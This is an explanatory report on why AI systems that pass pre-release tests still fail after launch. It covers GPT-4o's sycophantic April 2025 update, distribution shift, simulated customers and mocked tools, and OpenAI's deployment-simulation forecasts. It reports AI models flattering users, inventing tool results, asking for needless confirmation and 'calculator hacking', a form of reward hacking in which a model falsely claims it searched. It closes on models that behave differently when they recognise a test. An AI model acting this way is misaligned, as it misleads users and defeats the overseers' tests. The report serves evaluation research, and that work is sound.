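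These methods all estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur. The classic way to estimate the chance of meeting a kind that the tests have not yet revealed is the Good-Turing estimator, which comes from the problem of guessing how many animals belong to species that a naturalist has not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the bank's 10,000 tests turned up 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 0.2%, or around 2,000 conversations on the first day.

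Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a version of the procedure for bounding the chance of a new kind of failure. It remains valid even if testers check the result after every test and stop as soon as it is good enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. About 15% of sessions contained a failure. On average, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. That is a weak guarantee for so much testing, although a coarser list of failures would have required fewer sessions.

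As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee depends on the definition of a failure. A misspelt name and an emptied account count equally unless the testers distinguish between them. If the definition leaves out some kind of bad behaviour, the calculated risk can fall towards zero even if that behaviour appears in every conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, none of its release tests specifically counted sycophancy as a failure. The problem was not rare, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

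OpenAI usually develops several changes separately, tests each one, and combines them into a single model that it evaluates for launch. The changes in April included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI makes many such changes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate more agreeable answers higher, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

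Hill, Valentino-DeVries and colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk but had no measurement of it that could affect a launch. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

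Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that three employees described a Slack channel where the team discussed sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a fairly specific warning.

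The missing test and the overruled warning are separate failures. The offline tests and the A/B test could not reveal the sycophancy because neither measured it. The testers noticed that something seemed wrong, but managers gave their judgement less weight than the favourable numbers. A sycophancy test might have prevented the launch by giving the testers a measurement to support their concern. Even without one, the company could have delayed the update and asked the testers to find out what was bothering them.

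OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. How unreasonable it was at the time depends partly on how often testers object to updates that turn out well, which OpenAI's account does not cover. Their objection deserved a lot of weight if they rarely object, but little if they object to half of all updates.

The rollback began three days after OpenAI completed the rollout and returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. This removed the worst of the sycophancy, but GG was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

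### How changes that pass separately can fail together

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. This can happen when training reinforces whichever kind of answer has the higher total score. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer three points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points to the flattering answer. The candid answer still leads by 1.8 points with one change and by 0.6 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, so training pushes the model towards flattery. Tests of each change alone would miss this because the model would still tend to give candid answers.

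The numbers are invented, and the real cause may have been simpler. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH blamed one factor, the heavy weight that training gave to conversations users had liked. In its own account, OpenAI also emphasizes the new feedback signal, but lists memory and the other changes as possible contributors.

The same thing can happen at the bank without any training. One team instructs the agent to keep replies under 80 words. Another adds a tool that looks up overdraft fees and lists the exceptions last. Each change passes its own tests, but together they may produce short replies that leave out the exceptions. Five changes have 26 combinations of two or more, and ten have 1,013, so the bank cannot test them all.

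The bank does not have to test every combination, because customers will use only the one it releases. OpenAI tested its final combined model, so the interaction explains how the model became sycophantic but not why the tests missed it. A thorough test of the combination will still miss any fault it does not measure. The bank would notice that replies left out exceptions only if its test checked whether they were complete, as well as correct and short enough.

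### Why user approval did not reveal the harm

In an A/B test, a company can usually make up for noisy measurements by adding users, provided that harm lowers the ratings, even slightly. But if users enjoy the harmful behaviour, the ratings go up, and a larger test only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that answers look preferable without being better.

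The April A/B test was also weak because OpenAI had used much the same measure in training. It had rewarded the model for answers that users would rate highly, then took users' ratings as evidence that the model had improved. The model was likely to score well whether its answers had become more helpful or just more flattering. To tell the difference, the company needed a measure that training had not targeted, such as the opinion of its expert testers.

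A user can rate a reply within seconds, but the consequences of bad advice may take weeks to appear. A customer told by the bank's agent that borrowing more is a great idea might be pleased that day but regret the loan when repayments start. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

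A company cannot safely treat frequent or rising use as a sign that its users are doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

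Averages can also hide severe harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. Even if the new version harmed all seven, their ratings would barely change the average, and some of them might rate it highly.

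Many users stayed attached to GPT-4o after its problems were well known. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, officially because few people still used it. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had also found its potential for harm hard to contain.

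### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, better offline and A/B tests, and public notes on the known limitations of every update, however small.

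OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the new measurements within months. On conversations that resembled real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was less common with the main GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

The offline result warrants some caution because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. As with the thumbs-up ratings, the model may have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that training against obvious flattery helps in the short term but could eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The live results are more persuasive because they come from a random sample of replies to real users,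 but they too depend on a grader that can recognise subtle sycophancy.

On at least one occasion, OpenAI also kept its promise to announce small changes. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes an announcement that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier", with internal tests showing no increase in sycophancy. In the post, a developer complains that "Great question!" had begun to appear in replies where it had not before. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further test sets, including one for emotional reliance, and reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

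Outside researchers have since found improvements as well. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's own tests using long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models complied with its safety policies in about 99% of replies, up from 86% for an earlier model.

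This is good evidence that OpenAI's later models are less sycophantic, but weaker evidence that its decision process improved, because a model can improve without managers becoming more willing to delay a launch when testers are uneasy. The commercial pressure that favoured HH also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

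## How real customer traffic differs from test traffic

The rule of three gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate only if the test cases are a random sample of live traffic. Before launch, the bank's agent has no live traffic, so the bank tests it on old enquiries to human staff, questions written by employees, or conversations with simulated customers. All of these differ from what customers will send the agent, and what customers send keeps changing after launch.

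### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it receives in use. Let x be a customer's message, together with the earlier conversation and any account details available to the agent, and let y be the right answer. The probability of a pair is P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). Distribution shift can change either P(x), which is how often customers send that message, or P(y|x), which is the probability that y is the right answer to it.

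Covariate shift occurs when live traffic has a different distribution of inputs, P(x), from the test, but the same relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x). For example, the bank's test set might consist of full sentences that customers typed on its website. After launch, many customers write from their phones in fragments, or switch between English and Spanish. The right answers haven't changed, but the agent may misread more of the messages.

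In other cases customers ask the same questions but the right answers change, so P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Suppose the bank cuts its overdraft fee from $30 to $10 on 1 March. An agent that still quotes $30 on 2 March is wrong, but it will pass an offline evaluation whose agreed answers date from February, and a corrected agent will fail it. Alarms triggered by statistical changes in customers' messages cannot detect the problem, because the messages look the same. Somebody has to update the agreed answers, and the documents the agent reads, whenever the policy changes.

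The mix of request types can also change. The overall distribution of messages is P(x) = Σ P(k) × P(x|k), summed over all request types k. In a pure mix shift, P(k) changes but P(x|k), the distribution of messages within each type, does not. For example, more customers might dispute card payments in January, after the Christmas shopping season, although a typical dispute reads much as it did in November. This is a special case of a change in the inputs, and it is useful to treat it separately because the bank can calculate its effect.

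Suppose a bank's AI agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 20% of disputes. If disputes make up 5% of the test set, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If they make up 20% of live traffic, the rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%. At one million conversations a day, the bank would expect 19,500 failures but get 48,000, even though the agent has not changed. Going back to an earlier version would help only if that version handled disputes better. Sending disputes to human staff would lower the agent's failure rate to 1%.

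The bank could have predicted the 4.8% live failure rate if it had recorded test results by case type and estimated the live mix well. A test set of 10,000 cases would contain 500 disputes, enough to estimate their failure rate to within about 3.5 percentage points and the live rate to within about 0.7. With only ten disputes, the forecast would be nearly useless. The method also assumes that the extra disputes in live traffic resemble those in the test set. If they come from a new kind of scam, the agent may fail on more than 20% of them.

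### Prompts from other months, users and places

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence on shifts in real traffic. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about one million queries from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Seegmiller and Preum took the opening messages of English conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and divided them by time, place, and user group (how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it).

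They then fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of these prompts and their replies, producing 81 models, and compared the results in 192 settings. In one setting, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and a model trained on prompts from California both answered new prompts from California. GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The table's similarity score, MAUVE, is lower when two sets of prompts differ more. Random samples from the whole collection score 0.96.

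| What differed | Settings | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the answer of a model trained on the right kind of prompts. Both answers may have been acceptable, or both poor, so 73% is not a failure rate. If the bank's agent lost 73% of such comparisons, it might still give nearly all of its customers a correct balance.

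A loss rate also needs a baseline, since two equally good models that never tied would each lose half the time. With ties excluded, the models trained on older prompts lost 54% of their comparisons, which is only a small disadvantage. The experiment's design may partly explain why it was small. Each newer model was trained on all the months up to the test month, so its training data covered much of the same period as the older model's. The user groups had no such overlap, which could explain why their loss rate was twice as high even though their prompts were slightly more alike.

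The results for user groups and places are harder to interpret. A win rate of 1% or 2% is remarkably low for a model that shares its base with its opponent and had a similar amount of fine-tuning. One language model judged all of the comparisons, and Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that such judges have limitations. Some of the comparisons would be worth repeating with human judges.

The models had roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each was trained on no more than 10,000 prompts from a narrow group of users. A bank that fine-tunes a small model on its own past chats is in a similar position, and its agent may do worse when the bank opens it to business customers or to another country. The 73% figure is probably a poor guide for a bank that rents a leading general-purpose model, which has been trained on far more varied data. The largest model in the study did no better than the smaller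 ones, but the range of sizes is too narrow to show how much larger models would do. The finding that prompts differ between periods, groups and places does not depend on the models' size, although the specific differences will have changed since 2024.

### Real people and simulated customers

Developers can also imitate customers poorly. A scripted test sends the same messages whatever the agent replies. If the agent asks which of two payments the customer means, the script sends its next line without answering. Many developers therefore have a second language model play the customer. They give it a goal, such as changing a flight, and let it respond to the agent.

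In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks to check how realistic the simulations were. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable of the 31 simulators. A developer who relied on that simulator would have expected the agent to fail about 22% of the time, but with people it failed 36% of the time.

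The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, simulators were more likely than people to suggest another approach and less likely to complain. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, and its overall realism score fell.

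The benchmark scored conversations by whether the database ended up in the expected state, and its scores often differed from the customer's own view. People considered 71% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Comparing people with simulators is still fair, because the same rule applied to both, but neither success rate is a good guide to how many customers would leave satisfied.

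The error introduced by simulating customers varies, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. On the same benchmark's retail tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators were least representative of people who spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English, so a bank could get a reassuring average score and still miss problems for some of its customers.

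A study of medical advice provides the clearest comparison of a model alone, a model with real people, and a model with simulated people. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

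| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one.

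Information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full description, partly because people left out symptoms. Even when a model had mentioned the right condition, many people did not include it in their answer. This was partly understandable, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right. A grader reading the transcripts would have marked many of these conversations as correct. The bank could make the same mistake if it checks whether the agent stated the right fee but not whether the customer understood which fee applied.

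The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble for real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, whereas real people varied much more. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated and human scores for naming conditions. Exam questions on the same conditions were also a poor guide to how well people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

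The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on their own. It is less clear how much better people would do with them, because some of the errors came from what people typed and how they interpreted the answers. The participants were also acting out a scenario for a small payment. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so.

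### Requests spread over several messages

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user began by giving only part of the information the model needed. An offline evaluation usually supplies all of it at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message.

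One of their examples is an arithmetic problem about a boy preparing for a snowball fight. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The right answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the user starts by asking how long he will need and mentions the melting last. A model that answers just before that message will give three hours, an answer it then has to replace.

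Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. The task closest to the bank's agent was turning a request into the right software calls, and GPT-4.1's score on it fell from 94.7% to 62.9%. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers.

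Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The researchers compared a model's good runs on each instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Splitting the instructions across messages lowered the good scores by about 16% but more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to around 50 points. A bank that tests each multi-message case once may therefore conclude from one success that the agent can handle it, even if the next customer with the same request will get a wrong answer.

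The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported a loss of 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. These are absolute differences, so they are not comparable with the 39% and 33%, but they suggest that the newer model's loss is smaller by a little under a third.

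The same researchers tested whether a model's own earlier replies contributed to the failures. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the new answer was right in 51% of the conversations that had failed, but wrong in 15% of those that had succeeded. Earlier replies therefore mislead models, but a bank that deleted them would also lose useful information.

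The problem persists even when an agent looks up documents, as the bank's agent would to answer a question about fees. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every retrieval method it tested did worse when the question was split across several messages, and the method with the best single-message results lost the most. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used follow-up questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, though follow-up questions may also be inherently harder.

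How much of this a bank would see depends on its customers. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural conversation. They expect real users to cause more trouble, because their simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed. But *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user was passive and did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, though many people would. Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite fault in customer-service simulators, which gave away too much at the start.

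Developers can train models to handle instructions that arrive in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. A bank that rents its model has fewer options. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, repeating all of the customer's earlier messages at every step recovered only 15% to 20% of the loss, and warning the model in its system prompt helped by about 1%.

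### How a launch changes the traffic

Even a perfect sample of traffic from the week before launch would soon be out of date, because the launch itself changes who contacts the bank. The old enquiries come from customers who were willing to wait for a member of staff. An agent that replies in seconds will attract people who would never have telephoned, and they may ask different questions. A pilot that relies on volunteers has a similar weakness, since people who try a new service early are likely to be more comfortable with the technology than those who come later.

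Traffic also changes as people learn what a system can do. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts chosen to show how traffic had shifted. The later prompts tended to be longer, less casual and more exact in their instructions. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. The sample is small, and the researchers present it as a source of hypotheses, but a similar shift could happen at the bank. Customers who find that the agent is good at checking balances may discover that it can also handle a disputed payment, and tell their friends. Disputes could then rise from 5% of traffic to 20%.

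Some people will test the agent deliberately. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues apparently held back information to see whether the model would reach the right conclusion without it. Others will try to get a refund they are not owed. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is such an attempt. The bank would see about one a day while the new agent handles 1% of traffic, and about 100 a day at full release. If somebody then posts a method that works, the rate might rise to one in 1,000, or 1,000 attempts a day. The bank would have gained almost no experience with these attempts during the early stages of the rollout.

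A/B tests avoid part of this problem because both versions receive the same kind of traffic on the same days. The bank can still tell which version is better for its current customers. But the failure rate it measures in the first week may not hold in the tenth, and the better version may not stay better if the mix of traffic changes.

### Traffic shifts as a cause of rollbacks

These studies show that customer traffic differs from test traffic and that the difference can make a system perform worse. None of them followed a company's system from a change in traffic to a decision to withdraw it, so they do not show how many rollbacks drift has caused. Sinch's survey does not show this either, because its reasons for rollbacks describe the failure rather than what led to it. For example, a bank that withdrew its agent for quoting last year's overdraft fee would probably report a hallucination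 rather than the change in the fee.

To tell whether drift caused the failures, the bank would need to run the same version of the agent on saved traffic from before and after the trouble began, and check its responses against the correct answers for each date. If the failure rate rose only on the later traffic, the cause was probably a change in customers' requests or in the right answers. Without this test, the bank could easily mistake a fault in the agent's tools or data for drift. OpenAI found that mismatches between the test and live environments contributed more to its largest errors than shifts in traffic did.

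## How the test environment differs from the live system

An agent's behaviour depends on the customer's message, what the agent's tools return, the data the company holds about the customer, the agent's memory of earlier conversations, its permissions, and settings such as the system prompt. Environment fidelity is how closely a test reproduces these conditions. If fidelity is low, an agent can handle a request correctly in a test and then mishandle the same request from a real customer.

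### An address change with a mocked tool and a live one

Developers usually test customer-service agents on mocked tools, which accept the same calls as the real ones but return invented replies. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) explains why live tools are unsuitable for large tests: they limit the number of requests, many have no separate test version, and a test could change a real customer's data.

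Suppose that in a test, a customer asks the bank's agent to change her address to 210 Mill Street. The agent calls a mock tool to read her record, which returns an invented customer with one address. The agent then sends the new address to a mock update tool, which checks that no field is missing and immediately reports success. The agent confirms the change. It passes the test because it used the right tools and gave an accurate reply.

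After launch, a real customer sends the same message. Her record contains a home address and a separate mailing address, and the agent has to work out which one she means. It picks the home address and calls the update tool. The bank's database is busy and takes 12 seconds to make the change, but the tool stops waiting after 10 and returns an error. The agent tries again, so the database records a second change of address within a minute, and the bank's fraud rules lock the account. The agent then wrongly tells the customer that her address has not changed.

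If one conversation in a hundred involves a change of address and 0.5% of those updates time out, the agent will face a timeout about 50 times a day. A mock that always replies instantly will never produce one, however many tests the bank runs.

The test environment can also differ in more mundane ways. The test account may have wider permissions than a real customer's login, so a lookup that worked in the test fails in production. The agent may start every test with an empty memory, but in production it may remember a customer's instruction from last month to send everything to her office. An engineer may also have given the model more time to reason in testing than the bank allows in production.

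Simulated tools, or mocks, are often least realistic when something goes wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared mocks with real tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Mocks built only from the tools' documentation returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes and formats. An agent can ask for a missing apartment number if the error identifies it, but has to guess if the reply is only "invalid request". Mocks built after exploring how the real tools behaved scored about three times as high as the documentation-only mocks on two measures of text similarity to the real replies.

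Developers can make mocks fail on purpose. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) suggests returning a temporary error on the first call to see whether the agent recovers. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) injects errors into 25% of calls and argues that such mocks are a sufficient substitute for real services, because choosing a tool, filling in its fields and recovering from errors all depend on the tool's interface, which a mock can copy exactly. This argument is persuasive for those skills. But the bank's agent went wrong because it received an error for a change that still went through. An injected error that leaves the mock's records unchanged would not reproduce that case, and the test might even reward the agent for trying again.

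### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a way to make the whole test more like production. They work at OpenAI, which already has a large stock of real conversations with its earlier models.

The researchers first remove identifying information from recent conversations and choose user messages at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers can add to their list of known ones. Next they freeze the graders, which are the instructions a language model uses to decide whether a reply counts as a given misbehaviour. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast of that misbehaviour's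 rate in the live system. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results. If they changed the graders in between, they could mistake a stricter definition for a worse model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about completed work. The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but fixed them before looking at the live results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

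The traffic came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and software that connects to the models through OpenAI's programming interface. A bank's customer-service agent would normally use that interface, so the study does not directly measure how well the method works for such agents.

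#### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes (92%) in which a forbidden-content category's live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had provoked failures before, was right on 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 predictions were retrospective. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the existing test on 16.

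In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of live rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the live rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The results for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to very poor, as these examples show (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
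|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true despite reasoning that they are not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A much simpler forecast is that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues scored this forecast and the simulation's by the probability each gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

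A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't rely on the simulation for some categories and the old rates for the rest. It also can't use the old rates to predict an increase, and predicting increases is the main reason to run a test before release. The average is sensitive to a few common behaviours. Excluding the poor forecast for facts presented as true would have made the simulation more accurate on average than the old rates, while excluding the excellent forecast for tool results would have left it much further behind.

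The researchers also found two errors in their analysis after they had seen the live results. One made the difficult-prompt test look worse than it was, and the other made the old rates look less accurate than they were. Correcting these errors weakened the case for the simulation. Williams and colleagues say its remaining advantage over difficult prompts (p = 0.047) should not be considered confirmed.

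#### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for the answer. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. At the bank, an agent might use its document search to add up three overdraft fees, then tell the customer that it had looked up the total.

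Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, but this is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At a million single-reply conversations a day, that would mean 352 cases instead of 17. The simulation had also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2, but the rate more than tripled.

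To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic and from GPT-5.2's. Let F be the original forecast, R the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and P the live rate. The total error is P/F = (P/R) × (R/F). R and P share the same model and kind of traffic, so P/R measures the error from the test environment. R and F share the same model and environment, so R/F measures the error from using older conversations. The forecast can be right by luck if these errors cancel out, as when the environment halves the measured rate and the older prefixes double it.

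The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have lowered the measured rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from that used in production, a fault they have since corrected.

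This comparison probably understates how much traffic can matter, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart and served much the same users in the same product. A bank that gives its agent a new ability, or launches its first agent, has no comparable conversations to replay. The simulation also covers only the next reply, and an older model wrote the earlier ones in the prefix, so it can miss cases where the new model errs because of its own earlier answers, as Laban's team found models do. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several replies did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments.

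#### Simulating tools

Tools make replay harder because their results depend on things outside the conversation. If the bank replays last month's request for an address change, the customer's record will already contain the new address. Letting an unreleased model act on the live database would avoid this problem but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which the company's employees had used its coding agent. The imitator had access to what the tools had returned in the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and replies, and read-only network services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the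 time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A session that looks real to a language model could still differ from a live one in ways that matter. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use, which is better evidence that the simulation is realistic. The bank could copy most of this approach by saving its tools' replies, including errors and delays, along with the customer's record at the time of each request. But if the new agent makes a call that the old one never made, the tool imitator has to invent the reply.

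### Whether models recognise tests and behave differently

A test can also mislead because the model recognises it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it believes somebody is checking could pass every safety test and still cause harm after release. This requires the model both to recognise the test and to change its behaviour as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

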